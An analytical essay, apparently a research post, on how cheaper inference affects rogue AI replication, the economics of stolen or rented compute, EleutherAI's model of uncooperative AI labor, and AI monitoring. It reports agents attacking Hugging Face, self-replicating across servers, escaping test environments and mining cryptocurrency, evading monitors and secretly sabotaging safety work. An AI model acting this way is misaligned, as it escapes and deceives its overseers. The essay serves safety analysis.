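| The halt system reported in November | 35 seconds | 3 | 31 |
| Longest delay under the August rule | 1 hour | 320 | 3,200 |
| The failed shutdown on September 20 | 2.5 hours | 800 | 8,000 |
| The response on July 19 | 5.5 hours | 1,800 | 18,000 |

After a tenfold gain, defenders have to stop the agents ten times as fast to limit them to the same number of actions. People can't keep up for long, though an automatic system may not need to, because 31 actions are still few. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a system gives the order to stop. In July, the order came eight days after the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server, so a faster switch would have saved only the last few seconds.

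OpenAI also uses its strongest models to look for gaps in its containment before other agents find them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models found, including ways to escape from reinforced virtual machines, reach the internet and send messages between isolated tasks. Garfinkel and Dafoe's search for flaws favors the defender here. OpenAI can search with copies of the model it wants to contain, so the two sides should find many of the same flaws, and OpenAI can repair its own systems without waiting for anyone else to install a patch.

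A pause delays the developer, and competitors don't have to join in. The Next Web reported that, a few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI stopped its models after they embarrassed it in public and harmed another company. It might be slower to act on a subtler warning, as it was in June.

METR's May 2026 report, as summarized in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, found that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against active efforts to shut them down. The July attack is consistent with both parts of that finding, but it is a poor guide to how long the second part will remain true. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to deceive human reviewers, and the agents' plans required them only to finish a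 test. An AI that expected people to switch it off would have reason to hide its reasoning, attack the halt system first, or move to computers that its developer doesn't control.

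## Rogue AI running on rented or stolen computers

OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face by switching off its own machines. A rogue AI on rented or stolen computers uses hardware that belongs to many owners, most of whom don't know what is running on it. Cheaper inference can also help it add more hardware, because each copy can run on smaller machines and more easily pay its own rent. The ratio arithmetic leaves out this growth because it assumes that a rogue AI's computing power is fixed.

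### METR's threat model

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, describes the stages a rogue AI population would have to go through. A model first gets out of its developer's control, for instance because somebody steals it. Its copies then earn or steal money, which they use to get more chips and run more copies. Throughout, they have to avoid being found and switched off.

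Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier that would stop a rogue AI population from growing to match thousands or even millions of human workers. They estimated that a 5 percent share of one kind of email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They also estimated that gaming graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop, provided about a tenth of the computing power then available for inference.

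METR nevertheless decided to give the threat lower priority in its work. A year later, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still named rogue replication as one of two main precursors of an AI takeover, but it thought agents developed in the following six months were very unlikely to manage such replication. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR's aggressive projection kept that task length below 20 hours over the six months, which it considered too short for rogue replication. Rogue agents would also have to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to catch them, and earlier agents had made catastrophic errors even when stocking a vending machine.

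That forecast extended only to about May 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites METR figures according to which the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 20 hours in just under a year. METR never claimed that the danger starts at 20 hours, but its old forecast is no basis for reassurance about the agents of 2027. METR has since concentrated on rogue agents inside AI companies, the subject of the main study in its *Progress Report* (2026).

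### Whether the world could keep chips away from rogue AI

Six months before METR's analysis, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) compared self-sustaining AI to an endemic virus. The paper said the AI's numbers would probably level off at some point, but it would be very hard to get rid of.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in a reply to Segerie's post. He argued that a rogue AI would operate at the fringes of society and constantly fight off attempts to shut it down, while trying to keep up with the leading laboratories on far fewer chips. He was more worried about the millions of possibly misaligned models that people would deploy on purpose, some of them to do AI research. He expected crime by rogue AI to be hard to stop, but thought the authorities could fairly easily keep the AI from spending the proceeds on computing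 power. He also thought a rogue AI would be easier to detect the more copies it ran.

Another participant agreed with Ngo about scale, saying that the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply and that their position would worsen as people handled new chips more carefully. But this participant doubted that even a concerted effort would eliminate them all, since insurgents and hacker networks have often survived such efforts. Someone else in the discussion had just rented 24 Nvidia H100s, then among the best chips for AI, without any identity check.

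Ngo also argued that if governments could agree to slow down AI development, they could agree to throttle rogue AI too. One reply was that powerful AIs already at large might make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work. That number is a guess, but the point is reasonable, because a rogue AI wouldn't be bound by the limits placed on laboratories.

A rogue AI would lose access to most of the world's AI computing power if five American companies refused to serve it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of that power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

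The five companies would have to recognize a rogue AI before they could cut it off. Owners rent out many of their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company, not the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own hardly any of the chips they use. So the 71 percent measures how much the five companies could cut off, not how well they know their customers.

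Owners outside the big five still have many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working supply at 10 to 15 percent. Together, these figures imply a world total equivalent to roughly 12 to 17 million H100s, of which between 3.5 and 5 million belonged to owners outside the big five.

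A rogue AI that made $300 million a year from fraud, in line with METR's estimate, could keep about 11,400 H100s running at a rental price of $3 an hour each. That is less than a tenth of a percent of the world's supply. METR and its critics can both be right, because a rogue AI kept from using 99.9 percent of the world's chips could still have enough to run about 1,400 copies that need eight chips each, or 11,400 that need one.

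### When a copy fits on a smaller machine

The number of chips a copy needs also determines which machines can run it. In a hypothetical example, a rogue AI can access 3,600 top chips in machines of different sizes, and each copy needs eight chips in the same machine. Developers then create an equally capable model that needs only one chip.

| Machines within reach | Chips in each | Copies before the gain | Copies after the gain |
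| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 | 100 | 800 |
| 400 | 2 | 0 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | | 100 | 3,600 |

Efficiency has risen eightfold, but the rogue AI can run 36 times as many copies, because 2,800 chips that were useless to it before can now run one copy each. Defenders who already own large servers can run only eight times as many. If they devote 50,000 chips to defense, as in the example at the start, they go from 6,250 copies to 50,000, but their advantage shrinks from about 62 times as many copies as the rogue AI to about 14 times as many.

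Chip controls also become less effective. A rule requiring owners to inspect every eight-chip server would have covered all the rogue copies before the gain, but covers only 800 of 3,600 (22 percent) afterward. Extending the rule to every machine with one good chip would affect far more owners, including small businesses and perhaps people who play video games.

The owners of small machines also gain something, since each could now run a capable defensive copy, but they might not do it. Many of PaperCut's customers hadn't even installed a free patch.

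Some efficiency gains don't reduce the minimum hardware a rogue AI needs. A machine has to hold the model's parameters in memory, so that minimum depends mostly on the size of the model. If engineers get the same chips to answer ten times as many requests, a rogue AI gets more work out of each large server but still can't use a server too small to hold the model. The minimum isn't strict, because separate machines can split one copy of the model between them if their connection is fast enough.

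### Models that copy themselves

Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research measured how much hardware a self-copying model needs. They told open-weight models from the Chinese Qwen family to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy themselves onto it and launch the copy. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Rent per hour | Runs that produced a working copy |
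| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 2 H100s | $5–8 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 1 A100 | $1–2 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 1 A100 | $1–2 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 1 A100 | $1–2 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The A100 is an older and cheaper chip than the H100. With so few runs, the smallest model's lead over the largest could be luck, but the smallest model did at least about as well on much less hardware. The two models with 35 billion parameters need the same chip, and only the newer one succeeded. According to Air and colleagues, the two newer models are also small enough to run on the best gaming graphics cards.

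In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. Each new copy attacked the next server. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in after the first instruction. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported that shutting down one infected computer wouldn't stop such an attack if working copies existed elsewhere.

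These results fall far short of showing that a rogue AI could spread across the internet. The researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them the name of each target. Every server had one easily exploited flaw and no defenses. A real target would also need suitable chips, which few publicly reachable servers have. Air and colleagues think that finding servers with both the chips and a usable flaw would probably be the main bottleneck. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, which measured a rise in self-replication ability from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025 but reported no model that tried to copy itself spontaneously.

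As a rough calculation, suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour and always has another weak server to attack. With a success rate of 33 percent, one copy becomes more than 900 in a day. With 6 percent, the rate of the largest Qwen model on its third round of targets, one copy becomes four. The faster population would soon run out of weak servers, and its growth would then depend much more on the supply of new targets than on its speed.

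Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than any Qwen model, with a success rate of 81 percent, but it was installing a copy of Qwen because it has no access to its own parameters. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that a model as powerful as Mythos can't currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. So the models small enough to spread easily are worse at hacking than the ones that are too big to do so.

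How long this remains true depends on how much ability fits into a small model. *Algorithmic perfection*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, warns that a model with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained for the purpose, might spread like the ILOVEYOU computer worm of 2000. One reader hoped that the skills for rogue replication would always require a much larger model. The newer Qwen models are some evidence against that, though copying files to a defenseless server is much easier than surviving for months while people try to shut the model down. Defenders will also have larger models by then, and if they use them to fix the easy flaws, the skills that once let a small model break into computers may no longer work.

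### When a copy earns more than it costs

A rogue AI that rents computers has to earn enough to pay for them. According to Segerie, if a chip costs $1 an hour and an AI can keep earning $1 an hour by itself, something like exponential growth can begin.

To allow for shutdowns, let a copy earn r dollars an hour and need k chips, each of which rents for p dollars an hour. Every month, the authorities or the owners shut down a share d of the copies before they earn anything. If the others spend each month's income on the next month's rent, the number of copies changes every month by a factor of

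(1 − d) × r / (k × p)

and the population grows if

(1 − d) × r > k × p

Suppose a copy earns $4 an hour, each chip rents for $1 an hour, and a fifth of the copies are lost each month. The two columns compare a model that needs eight chips with one that needs a single chip.

| Month | Copies that need 8 chips | Copies that need 1 chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 3,200 |
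| 2 | 160 | 10,240 |
| 3 | 64 | 32,768 |

Before the eightfold gain, each copy brings in less than it costs, so the population dies out even if the defenders do nothing more. After the gain, the population more than triples every month. The ratio arithmetic counts the gain once, but here it compounds every month, so after three months the rogue AI has 512 times as many copies as it would have had without it. A fall in chip prices would have the same effect.

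This growth must eventually stop, because the copies will either run out of victims or customers or become so numerous that the police notice. By then, there may still be many more copies than at the start.

Running one of the small Qwen models all year costs between about $9,000 and $18,000, well below a skilled worker's salary in a rich country. Air and colleagues didn't test whether a model could earn enough to cover that cost. The closest case in the recent evidence comes from researchers linked with the Chinese company Alibaba, who say an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Live Science mentions it only briefly. Mining is rarely profitable on chips rented at the market price, but an agent that uses its developer's chips pays no rent. If p is zero, a rogue population can grow without earning anything, as long as it gets into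 new machines faster than owners remove it from old ones.

### Competition for customers and chips

The table assumes that a copy still earns $4 an hour after the gain. But everyone else can now run the same model for an eighth of the cost, and competition pushes down what customers will pay for its work. If a copy's earnings also fall eightfold, to 50 cents an hour, the monthly factor returns to 0.4 and the population shrinks as it did before. This is the symmetry argument in economic terms. The symmetry doesn't have to be exact in this example, because growth stops if earnings fall below $1.25 an hour.

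One participant in a later LessWrong discussion gave the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. If someone had been its only owner in 2011, they could have become rich, but a business built on it today would lose to competitors with much better models. A rogue AI that can't keep up with the leading laboratories has the same problem, because its skills lose value every year.

Legitimate companies bid for the same chips. A company that earns $4 an hour from running the one-chip model can pay up to $4 an hour for the chip. A rogue AI with the same model and earnings can pay no more than $3.20, because it loses a fifth of its copies every month. As long as enough companies want chips, they will push the rent above what the rogue AI can afford. More generally, open competition drives k × p toward r, and then the growth condition fails for any d above zero.

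This is a strong reply to the idea of a rogue AI that rents servers and does honest work, but it is weaker against crime, which is where METR expected much of the money to come from. A rogue AI committing fraud would compete with other criminals rather than with law-abiding companies. Those criminals can use cheap AI too, so the takings per copy would probably still fall as more of them pursued the same victims and as banks and email providers improved their filters. But the takings might not fall as fast as the cost of inference.

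Competition for chips doesn't affect a rogue AI that steals them. One participant in these debates called the contest unfair because defenders have to pay for their AI labor, while the invader's runs on stolen machines. The reply was that people guard what is valuable, so an owner who could earn good money from an idle chip is likely to notice somebody else using it. That probably holds for large data centers but is less convincing for forgotten office machines. Smaller models also make more of those machines useful to a thief.

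### Searching for rogue copies

Defenders can also stop the growth by finding more copies. The share they have to shut down each month is

1 − (k × p) / r

If the rogue AI earns $4 an hour and pays $1 in rent, defenders have to shut down 75 percent a month, far more than the 20 percent in the example. But they don't have to rely on searching alone. If competition cuts earnings to $2 an hour and raises the rent to $1.50, shutting down 25 percent a month is enough.

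Cheaper inference helps defenders search for rogue AI. A cloud company could have AI look through the activity on all its servers, which would have been too expensive before. A model that copies itself can be detected because it has to move a large file, about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model, and then keep its chips busy. But ordinary AI businesses also move large models and keep their chips busy all day, so a search would produce many false alarms. And if the model shrinks to an eighth of its size, defenders have to notice a file of only about 15 gigabytes.

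Defenders would also have to be much faster. Making one copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's experiments. Air and colleagues contrast this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intruder, according to the security company Mandiant. A large provider with automatic monitoring might be almost as fast as the attacker. But a security practitioner who joined the LessWrong debate estimated that at least two in three companies couldn't hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. The practitioner made this estimate after allowing for a biased sample, since their customers often call during or just after a break-in. The practitioner also didn't see most companies adopting AI to secure their systems in advance, and said that IT departments rarely ran even the simple scripts that find the worst problems.

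## EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labor

Ngo worried more about misaligned AI models that companies deploy on purpose, including for AI research, than about rogue AI running on rented or stolen machines. In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a mathematical model of that danger. It splits the AI labor used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative pools, and tracks the uncooperative share as total AI labor grows. In the central case, that share rises from 5 percent to about 25 percent, even though both pools are equally good at reproducing themselves.

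### Two pools of AI labor

EleutherAI calls labor uncooperative if a thorough later audit would flag it as misbehavior and it tends to make future AI systems misbehave. An example is safety research that an AI secretly does poorly so that its successor is harder to correct. Cooperative labor tends to produce more cooperative labor. The model counts tasks rather than AI systems, so an AI that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks contributes both kinds of labor.

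In EleutherAI's model, uncooperative AI labor can reproduce itself, which is called self-propagation. People and cooperative AI also produce some by accident, for instance through training that rewards the wrong thing, which is called leakage. The model has no leakage in the other direction, because a careless mistake is unlikely to make an AI more cooperative.

People and cooperative AI also build up ways to detect and fix misbehavior, while uncooperative AI builds up ways to avoid detection. Detection gets harder as automation grows, because an AI that runs a whole research project is harder to check than one that answers a few questions. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated introduction to the model, compares this to a thickening fog.

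### The equations

Let A be the total AI labor that goes into building AI, and H the human labor, which stays constant. The units are chosen so that if A equals H, taking the AI away would roughly halve progress. The other quantities are:

- u, the uncooperative share of AI labor, and c = 1 − u, the cooperative share
- h = H/A, the amount of human labor per unit of AI labor
- L, the leakage rate, or the fraction of people's and cooperative AI's work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI
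- P, how well uncooperative labor reproduces itself compared with cooperative labor
- R, the fraction of uncooperative labor that existing fixes catch
- δ, the fraction of the caught labor that is lost, while the rest becomes cooperative
- γ, how quickly new labor changes the makeup of the whole workforce

Before any fixes, the workforce produces uncooperative labor at the rate

G = L(c + h) + Pu

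The fixes catch a fraction R of this, which leaves

U = (1 − R)G

New AI labor of both kinds comes to

T = c + h + Pu − δRG

The uncooperative share then moves toward its share of the new labor:

u′ = γ(U/T − u)

The prime stands for the rate of change per e-fold (about 2.7-fold) growth in A. Human labor doesn't grow, so h′ = −h.

R depends on a race between monitoring and evasion. Let b be the stock of problems that developers know about but haven't fixed, s the stock they have fixed, and e the stock of blind spots, all per unit of AI labor. These change according to

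b′ = M/T − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = E/T − e

where ρ is the rate at which developers fix known problems. New monitoring coverage is M = m(c + h), and new blind spots are E = nT + vmu. Here m is how much coverage a unit of labor produces, n is the number of blind spots that come with each unit of new AI labor, and v is how much better uncooperative labor is at evasion than cooperative labor is at monitoring. Monitors then see a fraction O = (b + s)/(b + s + e) of all misbehavior, and fixes catch the smaller fraction R = s/(b + s + e).

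| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u at the start | 5% | Observed misbehavior of 2.5%, doubled because monitors may miss half |
| h at the start | 5 | An estimate that AI speeds up AI developers by about 20% |
| L, for people and AI alike | 0.062 | The rate that would explain today's 5% |
| P | 1 | A starting assumption |
| O at the start | 50% | Tests in which monitors caught 30 to 90% of hidden side tasks |
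| ρ | 1.27 | Known misbehavior halves about every 4 months in Anthropic's reports on its models |
| R at the start | 28% | O × ρ/(1 + ρ) |
| δ | 0.7 | A judgment about how often fixes discard work |
| γ | 1.75 | A major model release about every 6 months |
| v | 2 | A judgment that evaders will try harder than monitors |
| m and n | About 1 each | An assumption that monitoring is just keeping pace today |

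The 2.5 percent figure comes from two kinds of evidence. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 4.8 percent of real traffic for its o3 model and 1.6 percent for the later GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind found that its Gemini models sabotaged 2 to 3 percent of simulated coding and research tasks, but the rate fell to fractions of a percent when the tasks looked more natural. Neither source measures misbehavior in actual AI research, where harder problems might lead models to cheat more often.

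### One round of growth by hand

Suppose AI labor has grown so much that human labor hardly matters, and that 95 of every 100 units are cooperative. In one round, each unit tries to produce one more unit like itself.

1. Leakage turns 6.2 percent of the cooperative pool's 95 new units, or 5.9, into uncooperative labor.
2. The uncooperative pool adds 5 of its own, for a total of 10.9.
3. Fixes catch 28 percent of these, or 3.1 units. That leaves 7.8.
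4. Of the 3.1 caught units, 2.1 are lost and the other 0.9 become cooperative.

The round produces 97.9 new units, and 8 percent of them are uncooperative. Adding the old labor gives about 185 cooperative units and 13 uncooperative ones. Both pools have grown, but the uncooperative share has risen from 5 to 6.5 percent. The share would rise faster if developers also retired some old models during the round, as they do in the full model.

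Without leakage or fixes, the 95 units would become 190 and the 5 would become 10. The uncooperative share would stay at 5 percent, as the symmetry argument predicts. EleutherAI sets P to 1 partly because of Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that each side can copy the other's methods of gaining influence. But the share depends on more than equal reproduction. Leakage alone would push it to 100 percent, and fixes alone would push it toward zero, so it settles where the two balance.

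The defender's starting advantage of 95 to 5 in AI labor doesn't last either. EleutherAI found that changing the initial share made no difference to the long-run result.

### Where the share settles

If fixes kept catching 28 percent of uncooperative labor, the uncooperative share in the model would settle at about 16 percent. In the central case it ends at about 25 percent, because a larger pool of uncooperative labor also produces more evasion. By then monitors detect only about a third of misbehavior, and fixes catch about 19 percent of that labor.

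EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high-risk. It chose this threshold somewhat arbitrarily and trusts the model less above it. The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 25% |
| Self-propagation 3–4% higher | Takeover |
| Self-propagation 30% lower | Just under 10% |
| Half as much leakage | Just under 10% |
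| Three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Known problems fixed six times as fast | Just under 10% |
| Known problems fixed almost at once | About 8% |

The last row shows why faster fixes have a limit: developers can only fix what they have noticed.

A change of only 3 or 4 percent has such a large effect in the second row because the pull back toward 25 percent is weak. By the model's equations, an uncooperative pool that had reached 50 percent would still produce about 49 percent of new labor. A slight improvement in its ability to reproduce turns that small disadvantage into an advantage, and nothing in the model then stops its share from growing.

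Nobody knows P to within 30 percent, let alone 3 or 4 percent, so the 25 percent figure is a poor forecast. EleutherAI also ran the model many times with values drawn from wide ranges, and the share ended below the 10 percent line in 35 percent of runs. When P and the leakage rate also varied over time, the proportion of such runs fell to between 20 and 29 percent, because good periods for cooperative AI add too little safety to offset the risk that a bad one leads to a lasting loss of control.

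Observed misbehavior gives some warning of a bad outcome. If it is no higher than today's when AI labor equals human labor, the chance of a good outcome in these runs rises from 35 to 60 percent. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29 percent. But for every good run, there was a bad run whose observed misbehavior stayed within two percentage points of the good run's, so low observed misbehavior can't prove that things are going well.

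A sudden drop in cooperation would be easier to notice. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is much less cooperative than the model before it. EleutherAI represents this as a jump in leakage to 0.9, and finds that observed misbehavior rises visibly before the new AI has had time to get better at hiding. Containing the problem would be harder than noticing it. Keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10 percent would take a 30-fold increase in both monitoring and the speed of fixes.

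### Cheaper inference as growth in AI labor

The model has no term for inference efficiency. One can interpret an efficiency gain as growth in A, since the same chips then do more AI work. But A measures how much AI contributes to building AI, and EleutherAI warns against equating it with raw quantities such as chip hours or finished tasks. Ten times as many copies of an AI might contribute much less than ten times as much if they all have to wait for the same experiments. The interpretation still has some support, because one of the two growth rates behind the model's timing is the growth of computing power multiplied by the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

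On this reading, a tenfold gain multiplies both cooperative and uncooperative AI labor by ten and leaves human labor unchanged. The table keeps the uncooperative share at 5 percent and R at 28 percent to isolate the effect of the gain.

| Human labor per unit of AI labor | Uncooperative share of new AI labor | Part of it due to self-propagation, before fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (today) | 5.1% | 12% |
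| 0.5 (after a tenfold gain) | 6.8% | 36% |
| Almost none | 8.0% | 46% |

In the central case, people's work leaks to the uncooperative pool at the same rate as cooperative AI's work, so the shift doesn't depend on people being more careful. While people do most of the work, they build most of the new AI, and the small uncooperative pool has little influence on what is built next. As AI takes over the work, that pool's influence becomes proportional to its size. Cheaper inference helps both AI pools equally, but it helps people less, and they are on the cooperative side.

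The growth rate of A doesn't affect where the share ends up. It multiplies every kind of production and cancels out of the equations, so fast and slow progress follow the same path on different dates. In the central case, the share passes 10 percent when AI labor is ten times human labor, which is 50 times today's level, or about 5.6 doublings away.

| Time for AI labor to double | Time until the share passes 10% |
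| --- | --- |
| 7 months | About 3 years and 3 months |
| 5 months (central estimate) | About 2 years and 4 months |
| 3 months | About 1 year and 5 months |

This cancellation depends on developers fixing problems faster as AI labor grows faster, which is doubtful if people have to approve each fix. The central value of ρ is roughly the doubling time of 5 months divided by the 4 months it takes to halve known misbehavior. If cheaper inference cut the doubling time to 3 months and halving known misbehavior still took 4, ρ would drop to 0.75 and the fraction of misbehavior that fixes catch would start at 21 percent instead of 28. EleutherAI reports that a repair rate below the central value leads to takeover in its model. So the speed of progress may matter a great deal after all, for the same reason it mattered to PaperCut's customers.

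### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that all misbehavior reproduces itself, which inflates its estimate of the danger more than any other assumption. Hardly any misbehavior does so today. For example, an AI that cheats on a coding test usually has no effect on how its successor behaves. EleutherAI made the assumption because it expects misbehavior to become better at spreading, and calls it a crude way to model that expectation. If only a tenth of misbehavior reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5 percent, far below the high-risk line.

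The model also leaves out how each side would respond to the other. Developers who saw a fifth of their AI labor misbehaving would probably stop expanding and spend more on safety, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, but the equations assume they carry on as before. A large uncooperative pool might sabotage its opponents as well as hide from them. The model also treats each pool as uniform, but if some uncooperative behavior spreads much better than the rest, it will come to dominate its pool, and P will rise over time.

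Several important values, including v and P, are little more than educated guesses. David Johnston, who directed the project, had AI systems gather most of the evidence and do the derivations, though people made the final judgments about the values. The prediction that newer audits should find more misbehavior in the same old models has some support from Anthropic's published scores, which tend to rise in this way. That fits the idea that monitors miss a lot at first, but the AI systems that judge the audits also changed between reports. The result also doesn't show whether misbehavior spreads, which is the more important question.

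Even so, the model's structure is more useful than its numbers. In the model, leakage and repair are reasons why two equally productive sides might not keep their shares, and developers can try to measure both.

### What a cheaper check buys

Cheaper inference should help the cooperative side most directly in monitoring, because it makes each check by an AI monitor cheaper. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that AI companies use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own models.

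But cheaper inference also increases the number of actions to check. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor checks every action, catches 90 percent of the harmful ones, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Inference then becomes ten times as efficient, and the company uses the gain to run ten times as many agents.

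| | Before the gain | After, with one check per action | After, with two independent checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions per day | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harmful actions | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of monitoring | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the middle column, the company pays no more than before and its monitor is just as accurate, but it misses ten times as many harmful actions. If a single one can be a disaster, that number matters more than the percentage missed. A second check would bring the number back to 10 and only double the cost if the two checks were independent, but two copies of the same monitor will tend to miss the same things.

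False alarms may be the bigger problem. People have to investigate them, and human labor doesn't get cheaper when AI inference does. AI can sort the alarms first, but again only as far as the company can trust it. EleutherAI leaves this cost out of its equations by assuming that fixes are never applied to cooperative labor by mistake.

Little public data exists on the overhead of monitoring, apart from the 20 percent reported for OpenAI's research runs. That overhead would fall if small models became good enough to do the monitoring, but a growing gap in ability between monitor and agent might then make the checks less reliable.

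Outsiders can rarely judge the coverage of monitoring, either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how well they oversee their agents' actions and how they divide their computing power, and gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. With such figures, outsiders could at least see whether monitoring was growing as fast as the work it covers.

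Monitoring every agent still isn't enough. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators inside AI companies to test whether monitors run everywhere the agents do, whether they would notice a rogue agent, and whether they can be trusted. Cheaper inference helps mostly with coverage. It helps less with recognizing misbehavior and does nothing to make the monitors honest.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company reviews its agents' activity after the fact and also uses isolated environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block some actions. It considers these and other measures likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive.

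### Models that are harder to monitor

So far this assumes that a monitor stays as accurate as before, but evidence from late 2026 suggests that accuracy is slipping. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. Its December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

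One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced AI review another's actions and the text it uses to plan them. That text is less informative if a model can do hard work without it. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

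AISI also told models to try to escape simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected environment, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would escape in practice, because AISI tested a version with its safeguards off and excluded the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. When those runs are included, about 16 percent ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

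AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Its test results can't be converted directly into a value of O for EleutherAI's model. In that model, however, if monitors could in the long run detect 40 percent of misbehavior instead of 50 while uncooperative labor was still rare, the uncooperative share would settle at about 41 percent instead of 25. Running the same monitor on more actions wouldn't make up the difference, because it can't recognize the additional misbehavior that goes undetected.

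Developers are therefore looking for evidence inside the model. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers had become more concerned about losing the ability to catch problems from outputs and written reasoning alone. The team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to working on tools that could improve safety within 18 months. Some of these tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

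*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described one such method in May. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the words must carry much of the information. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A readable description can still be wrong, because the training rewards good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth.

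Cheaper inference would help here. The model that writes the descriptions starts out as a copy of the one it describes, so using it on everything an agent does would be expensive. If inference cost a tenth as much, a company could inspect ten times as much of its agents' internal activity, provided it didn't spend all the savings on more agents.
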